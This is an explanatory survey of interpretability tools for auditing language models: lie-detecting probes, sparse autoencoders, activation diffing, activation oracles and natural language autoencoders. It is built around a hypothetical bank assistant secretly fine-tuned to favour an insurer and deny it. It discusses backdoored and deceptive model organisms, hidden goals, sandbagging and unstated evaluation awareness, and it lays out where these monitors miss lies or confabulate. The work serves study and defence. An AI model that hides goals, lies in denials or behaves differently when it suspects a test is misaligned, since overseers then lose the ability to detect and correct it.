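Suppose the contractor secretly trained the bank's assistant to recommend one insurer and to deny this when asked. A customer asks whether it favours any company, and it answers "No, I don't." An honest assistant could give exactly the same answer, with the same embedding, but the activations behind the two answers may differ. Since the bank runs this model on its own machines, the auditor can save the activations and look for signs that the answer is false.

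### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(lie | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If an activation has only two entries, (2, −1), and the probe has weights (1.5, 1) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) also test a simpler probe, whose weights are the average activation for lies minus the average for truthful answers. Both probes measure how far each activation extends along a chosen direction.

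A probe's weights are learned from labelled examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) run the same reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", through a model twice. The system prompt tells the model to pretend to be honest the first time and deceptive the second. They discard the activations for the last five tokens, where it becomes clear whether the statement is true, so that the probe has to learn from the effect of the instruction. The wording of the two instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, far more than the choice of layer or facts.

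The auditor then sets a threshold using a control set of ordinary, honest answers. If 10 out of 1,000 control answers score above 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 gives a false-alarm rate of 1% on answers of this kind, but the rate can be higher on other material. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set thresholds for detectors of harmful requests to give a 1% false-alarm rate on one collection of real chats, and the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another collection. The bank's auditor should therefore take the control set from the bank's own traffic.

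### How well probes detect lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues drew attention to this method in 2025. They trained a probe on simple facts and tested it on more realistic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading. Natarajan and colleagues cite AUROCs above 0.96 from that work. The AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

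Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported detecting at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found that the published code set the threshold on scores for single tokens instead of whole answers. After they corrected this, the detection rate on role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Newer tests cover more kinds of lies, and the results are worse. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested six detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. Natarajan and colleagues found that a standard probe scored an AUROC of only 0.374 on one set of lies that models told under pressure. Training the probe with instructions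 about lying under pressure raised this to 0.697, but no probe did best on every kind of lie.

An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. This happened on the hardest part of Liars' Bench, where models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question they had previously answered correctly. Moustafa and colleagues' standard probe scored 0.14 there, while a probe trained on half of that dataset scored 0.94 on the other half. The activations therefore contained a signal that distinguished these lies from honest answers, but the standard probe had learned a different signal.

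Al Zami and colleagues traced part of the problem to wording. One of their detectors flagged 88% of the false denials, but also 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, so it was detecting denials rather than lies. They then compared only answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama 3.3 70B, a detector for whether the model knows an answer scored 0.79, only slightly above the 0.73 that the best-scoring random directions reached.

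Lies that a model learned in training are even harder to detect. When Cooney and colleagues instructed 31 models to lie about trivia, the standard probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly classified as honest. The researchers also trained 13 model organisms to hide a behaviour, such as inventing citations, and to deny it. The probe's median on these was 0.52, barely better than guessing. They doubt that many earlier model organisms were lying, because a fine-tuned model may repeat a false denial automatically or come to believe it. They therefore kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the behaviour. A language model that read this reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the lies had been selected using the same reasoning.

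Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of the same types of model organism and one of their own. They trained larger probes, which read several layers and tokens at once, on 163,016 transcripts covering 28 families of falsehood. The AUROC for detecting false denials of a hidden goal was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at maths.

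Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model poses a problem much like the bank's. It steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. When the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with 2% false alarms. When the prompt identified the user as a free customer, for whom the model behaves normally, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. The bank's auditor should therefore run the probe under every system prompt the bank uses.

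A probe may not be necessary. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared its probabilities for the two possible answers. The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) likewise found that asking a censored model to classify its own answer was a strong baseline, though probes needed less compute and time. Nobody planted the censored models' falsehoods for research, so these models are a useful check on results from model organisms.

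If a provider is reluctant to open the whole model, access to one layer may be enough. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors with increasing access to four language models, starting with the text and then adding hidden layers from the output backwards. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial. Adding more layers did not always help detect kinds of lies that were absent from the training data.

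### Why half the flags can be wrong

Suppose 1% of the assistant's answers are lies, and a probe detects 95% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are lies, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 honest answers. Only 95 of the 194 flags, or 49%, are right. In general, if r is the share of answers that are lies, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is:

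rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

| Answers that are lies | Lies detected | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | 91% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 1% | 47% | 1% | 32% |
| 1% | 95% | 3.6% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 1% | 9% |

At a million answers a day, the bank would have 19,400 flags to check in the second row. A flag is only a reason to look at the logs for that answer. Asking the same question again and rerunning the probe adds little, because the errors are not independent. If the probe classifies one honest denial as a lie because of how the denial is worded, it will probably misclassify the next one too.

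### Whether the model uses the information

Suppose a probe on the loan assistant's activations identifies applicants' ethnic groups with 90% accuracy. That shows the activations contain this information, but the assistant may ignore it when deciding on a loan. Activations almost always contain enough information to identify the whole prompt, including the surname, so a flexible enough probe with enough training data could recover nearly anything that can be inferred from the text.

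A probe may also have learned the task by itself, without relying on anything the model worked out. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with meaningless labels. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept it for every occurrence. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

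| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, one can't tell whether a probe relied on the property of interest or on irrelevant features. At the bank, the auditor could assign every surname to a random group and train a second probe on those labels. They should also test the original probe on surnames absent from its training data, where memorising doesn't help.

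The right control depends on the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it reach the right answer directly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, with an AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another.

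Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. For that, the auditor has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. In steering, they add a chosen direction while the model is running:

h′ = h + c|h|v

Here v is the direction scaled to length 1, |h| is the length of the activation, and c sets the strength. The auditor could add the "ethnic group" direction to the loan assistant's activations and resample its recommendations. They should also try random directions at the same strength, because any large enough change to the activations will disrupt a model.

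Al Zami and colleagues ran such a test on Llama 3.3 70B with 27 role-play scenarios that each gave the model an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. They scored each answer 1 for disclosing the fact, 0.5 for partly disclosing it and 0 for hiding it. Adding a direction built from deceptive and honest role-play lowered the average from 0.48 to 0.20, while two random directions had no such effect. The direction from their standard lie probe lowered it by only 0.09, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.22 to a rise of 0.04. A direction that helps to detect lies may therefore have little effect on lying. The test was small, with one answer per scenario and an AI assistant as the only rater. The role-play direction may also have worked by changing how the model spoke. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that a method that detects deception may not control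 it.

If steering changes the loan decisions, the direction can influence them, but the model may not rely on it in normal use. If the decisions don't change, the model may encode the same information in another direction or layer. Either way, the auditor needs to test matched applications.

### Sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, the auditor has to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It breaks each activation into a few active features from a large learned dictionary, which the auditor can then search for anything unexpected. In a common version, the network computes the strength z of each feature and uses these strengths to rebuild the activation:

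z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Training adjusts the matrices W and constants b to minimise |h − ĥ|² + λ Σzᵢ. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty on the total strength of the features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Another version, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

A sparse autoencoder's features are numbered but not named, so a researcher or a language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and proposes a label such as "late payments". The label is a guess, since a feature that is active on Polish payslips might represent Polish documents, payslips in general or just the letter "ł". The auditor can test the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

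Sparse autoencoders have been disappointing as detectors. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that probes on autoencoder features sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding these probes to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that such probes were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar data, and gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. For lie detection, Moustafa and colleagues found that autoencoder features performed about as well as raw activations.

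The dictionaries also have gaps and vary from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a study of Llama 3 8B in which two runs on the same data shared only 30% of their features. Delisle and Tan trained their own dictionaries on Wikipedia text, and a dictionary like that may have no feature for payslips. The model may still favour an insurer even if the auditor finds no "favoured insurer" feature.

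Delisle and Tan also found that very large activations distort both the features and the usual quality score. In the middle layers of the models they studied, a few huge values cause a single direction to account for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in activations. At 99.9%, an autoencoder that reproduces this direction perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variation still explains 99.97% of the total. Their autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total but left 33% of the variation outside the main direction unexplained.

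The large direction also creates features that look important but don't recur. To rebuild the activation (6, 0), an autoencoder can use one feature, (1, 0), at strength 6, or two features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 5, because their second entries cancel out. TopK counts only the number of active features, so it does little to favour either solution. The sparsity penalty favours the first because its total strength is 6 instead of 10.

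Researchers often judge a feature's importance by removing it and measuring how much worse the model gets. In this example, removing one of the paired features leaves (3, −4), which has an error in an entry that should be zero. The feature therefore seems vital, although another training run may not produce it. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

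Delisle and Tan address this by removing the large direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, 4% to 39.5% of the top 50 features recurred without this change, and 73% to 99.5% recurred with it. Across the whole dictionary, though, only 44% to 68% of features recurred. Before relying on a feature, an auditor should check that it also appears in a separately trained dictionary.

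### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

If the auditor has both the original model and the contractor's version, they can run the same text through each and subtract the activations:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the differences at each position, used the model itself to convert the averages into related words, and used the averages to steer the fine-tuned model. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Its averaged differences produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it while asking for a joke about a barista and a physicist,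 its response mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

The researchers gave these results to a language-model agent that did not know what the models had been trained on. The agent used five further prompts to each pair of models and identified at least the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

These models may be unusually easy to read because their fine-tuning examples all share a theme. A model can improve its predictions on those examples by always representing the theme, even when it processes unrelated text. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing each fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction with the original model's. All three models they tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

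Mixing unrelated texts into the training data removed most of the trace, and even one for every ten training texts weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of unrelated and training text, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5, the mark for identifying only the general topic. Some models also learned the intended false facts less well. Broad fine-tuning like that used for chat assistants left little or no readable trace. If the contractor had fine-tuned the bank's model only on praise for one insurer, the auditor would have a good chance of finding out, but a few such examples among thousands of varied loan files would be much harder to detect.

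Comparing the two models' answers may reveal as much as a more elaborate method. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 prompts from real users to compare two methods that need only black-box access. The simpler one uses a language model to list the differences between the answers and group them into patterns. The other runs a separate model on the answers and uses a sparse autoencoder on its activations to find features that are more common in one set. The two were about equally accurate. On two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both detected that the newer one used more tables. Kempf and colleagues confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The simple method described this as using tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical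 bars and hyphens.

Both methods missed the planted behaviour in a model fine-tuned to assume that every user is a woman. The assumption never appeared in the model's answers to those 1,000 prompts, few of which could have elicited it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. An auditor with only black-box access would need prompts that make the model choose a gender, such as a request for a translation into a language where the verb depends on the speaker's gender.

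## Translating activations into words

A probe tests for one thing that the auditor chose in advance, and somebody has to label a sparse autoencoder's features before they are useful. Two newer tools produce text instead. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without a question. If the contractor has trained the bank's assistant to favour one insurer, the auditor could ask an oracle which insurer that is, or read descriptions of the assistant's activations and see whether an insurer keeps coming up. However, both tools are language models and can make things up.

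### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles for three open models and for Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from the company Anthropic. Each oracle is a further trained copy of the model it examines. The auditor first runs the audited model on some text and saves the activations from one layer. They then write a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, a row of placeholders (ordinary question marks) and a question, such as "Which insurer does the assistant prefer?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

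h′ = h + |h| v/|v|

Rescaling v keeps its direction but gives it the same length as h. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 20), the software rescales v to (0, 5) and adds it to h to get (3, 9). Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, and rescaling lets one oracle handle them all.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about a system prompt, such as what tone the assistant was supposed to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third kind, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the saved activations. Those examples don't need labeling, so they can be made from any text. Training took 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

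The main test used 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without using the word itself. The oracle's training included activations only from the original model. It identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. The word appeared nowhere in the text, so the oracle could not have found it just by reconstructing the text.

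An oracle's failure to find information is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people and gave them only a sentence with a person's name. When asked about that person's favourite food, sport and so on, the oracles for the open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, though the models scored over 80% when asked directly. The choice of layer also matters. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B named 6% of secret words from activations halfway through the model and 41% from activations three quarters of the way through.

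### When to believe an oracle

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when they have little information, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. An auditor therefore needs a well-calibrated confidence score, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared several ways to produce such scores, using 6,000 secret-word questions for each of four oracles.

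Asking the oracle how confident it was did not work. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time. Asking the same question 20 times with random drawing, and counting how many answers agreed, was much more informative. In one example, an oracle claimed 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but 75% of the repeated answers agreed in the first case and only 10% in the second. The AUROC in this table is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one:

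| Oracle for | Right in free text | Right when choosing from 20 words | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement over 20 answers | AUROC, choosing from 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The best method was to compute the oracle's probability for each word on a list of candidates. When answering in free text, the oracles often wrote something generic like "secret" or "password", which a fixed list rules out. The bank's auditor could list every insurer that the assistant might recommend. However, this method always picks a candidate, even if the assistant isn't biased towards any of them, so the auditor should run the same list on the original model as a control. It also doesn't help an auditor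 who has no idea what the contractor might have planted. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that such an auditor rank the free-text answers by agreement and check the top ones by hand. They also cite a study of Karvonen and colleagues' Qwen3 oracles on safety tasks, in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report that simple rewordings shifted the scores of oracles they had trained by 10% in either direction. One rewording changed "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second version suggests an answer, which an oracle can adopt without reading anything in the activation. An auditor who asks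 whether the assistant favours a particular insurer runs the same risk. Auditors should choose several neutral wordings before seeing any results and report the answers to all of them.

An oracle trained on a fine-tuned model's own activations can be worse at reading that model than an oracle trained on the original. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words and trained an oracle on each copy's activations. In the clearest case, the oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a copy hiding the same word. A linear probe could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them. The gap was smaller for copies that refused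 to discuss the secret at all, which were harder for every oracle to read. The bank's auditor should therefore use an oracle trained on the original download rather than on the contractor's version.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle must be given a question, and the auditor may not know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this need by training two models together. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short passages of text, called an explanation. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation must have carried much of the activation's information.

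Both start as copies of the audited model. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, and a final learned step converts its output into the rebuilt activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one, R(z), where z is the explanation:

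L = average of |h − R(z)|²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Training has two stages. Before training, the verbaliser has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at each cut-off. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the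 summaries. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new explanations. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

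The formula for L doesn't require readable text, so the two models could develop a private code, or the verbaliser could copy the input. To test for a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was relying mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. The verbaliser sometimes quoted the input, but the explanations were too short to hold all of it.

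The method requires a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the verbaliser generates about 500 tokens to explain a single activation. Explaining every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

The bank may not have to train its own natural language autoencoder, because Anthropic has released them for four open models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that these also work on lightly fine-tuned versions of the models, and that quality dropped noticeably only for the largest. They then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbaliser describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models that hid one. The most informative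 positions came before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether a verbaliser trained on whole activations can also interpret the difference between two. They used analogies such as king − man + woman, which should give "queen". When they did this arithmetic on activations taken at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the verbaliser's descriptions contained the expected word, and hardly any contained the subtracted one.

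### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

If an explanation captures something the model uses, editing the explanation should make it possible to change the model's behaviour predictably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The explanation at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times.

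Throughout the explanation, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and subtracted one rebuilt activation from the other. They then steered the model at the line break with the difference, a direction that should lead from rabbit to mouse. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation had no effect on this model.

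Since the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", the added direction may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem because its edit contained no numbers that the model could repeat. A system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, and the resulting direction produced more odd answers than a random direction did. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

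### Measuring unstated evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real customers. Auditors can search its written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this unstated evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. A language model then flagged the transcript if at least one explanation referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

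No one can directly observe whether the model "believes" it is being tested, so the researchers made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the measure moved as expected.

- **Tests against real use.** More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, two were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
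- **Steering.** The researchers built a direction from prompts that told the model it was being tested and matched prompts that didn't. Adding this direction raised the share of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share.
- **More realistic prompts.** They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble ordinary messages. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a note from someone who had just run the experiment. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

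The measure can suggest that one test arouses more suspicion than another, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspected a test in 20% of conversations. One reason is that a single flagged explanation out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, independently each time, it would still flag about 5% of transcripts. With one error in 100, it would flag 39%. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly, because it samples only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the written text did. The control group is also small, with two of 50 transcripts flagged. That is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is not clearly higher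 than the rate in real use.

Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would be simpler, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might lie, or might notice clues when asked that it had missed while answering.

Even if the measure changes in the right direction on average, it may be poor at picking out individual conversations. To test whether other methods could do this, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention testing in its reasoning (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026). When the system prompt said that the conversation was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in less than 1% of answers on every dataset. The researchers then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations.

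None of the methods tested worked reliably. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four datasets, and the best activation oracle reading had 0.63. The Jacobian Lens, which converts an activation into scores for words in the vocabulary, reached 0.72. On one of the four datasets, all three performed close to chance. Donnelly and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders. Their model reacted mainly to the format of exam-style questions. It used the sign on almost every question in a general-knowledge test but on only 5% of one set of harmful requests, so the results are weaker evidence about awareness of safety tests.

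### Confabulation

A confabulation is a specific claim in a generated explanation that nothing in the input or activation supports. In a typical case, the Claude Opus 4.6 verbaliser correctly identified a text's subject as Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the claims in many explanations against the input, and found that claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about specific details, such as supposed quotations.

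The researchers also generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true than those appearing once. If explanations of the bank assistant's activations mention "insurance" at eight positions out of ten and "a 2019 contract with Northern Mutual" at one, the auditor should pursue the first and ignore the second unless something else supports it. The eight mentions are weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because the same verbaliser wrote them all from neighbouring activations that share much of their content. The auditor should also check whether the customer had asked about insurance.

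Estimated rates of confabulation are high. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four natural language autoencoders Anthropic had released and found that the input contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in their explanations. For a text saying that Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation gave three different real names, all wrong.

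The explanations were still informative. Given only an explanation, another language model could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten options at least 96% of the time. An explanation can evidently convey what kind of text the model is reading while getting most of the details wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected training to reduce confabulation, because removing true claims from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the explanations became less accurate and worse written as the reconstruction improved. The results may differ because Lek and colleagues used different models and checked claims differently, but neither group found that better reconstruction came with fewer false claims.

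### Whether a good reconstruction makes a description true

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a high reconstruction score is the wrong kind of evidence for what auditors most want to know, because a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. Their example is the explanation that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the score would be the same even if the second part were false or missing.

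In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took explanations from the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. The original explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The replacement noticeably lowered the score for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, though the true share is probably higher because the test is not very sensitive. Paraphrasing the explanations also made little difference, but hiding the content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the gist.

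Dingeto also trained small models on artificial stories whose facts were all known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed a private code, in which false statements helped to rebuild the activation. A separately trained reconstructor could not use the code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their much larger models, but an auditor could check for them by scoring the explanations with an independent reconstructor.

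Lek and colleagues found another weakness, which is that the score can give no credit to a true and informative explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the explanation correctly says that it is one of the first two. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 or 4, an average of 2. Without the explanation, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the explanation doesn't reduce the average error even though it rules out half the possibilities.

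They therefore changed the task. In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation, and explanations score higher if they help to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), an explanation that rules out (0, 1) now helps. Compared with standard training, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% on Qwen, from 78% to 61% on Gemma and from 81% to 73% on Apertus, a Swiss open model. The explanations remained about as useful for answering questions, but most of their claims were still unsupported or contradicted.

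Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use explanations to generate hypotheses and do not treat reconstruction as proof. They test the hypotheses by other means, such as steering or searching the training data. Šekrst and Geld accept that this works for ordinary behaviour, but point out that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden goals and unstated evaluation awareness, where auditors need them most. Steering doesn't fully answer their objection. In the experiment with even numbers, it showed that the activation influenced the choice, but the activation might still represent a belief about the reward, the text of the instruction or just a tendency to give a certain kind of answer. Similarly, the three tests of evaluation awareness would give the same results if the model registered only that the wording was artificial, and not that it was being tested.

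They propose that auditors report what identifies an activation separately from what it supposedly does. Auditors should record a claim about what an activation does only after the claim has correctly predicted what happens when someone alters the activation. They should also publish the error rate on claims they can check, as a minimum estimate of the error rate on those they can't. These rules are reasonable for the bank. Auditors can check "The text concerns home insurance" just by reading the transcript, but they should treat "The model is concealing a preference" as a hypothesis until steering or matched customer questions support it.

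### Fewer false claims, and the limits of longer training

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained the verbaliser to make fewer false claims. After 500 rounds of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, they added 50 rounds in which another language model, acting as a judge, compared each explanation with the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. The explanations became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When the researchers used the same rewards and penalties from the start, the verbaliser learned to avoid errors by being vague. The judge ignored any claim about the model's inner state that it could not check, so this training does not address Šekrst and Geld's main objection.

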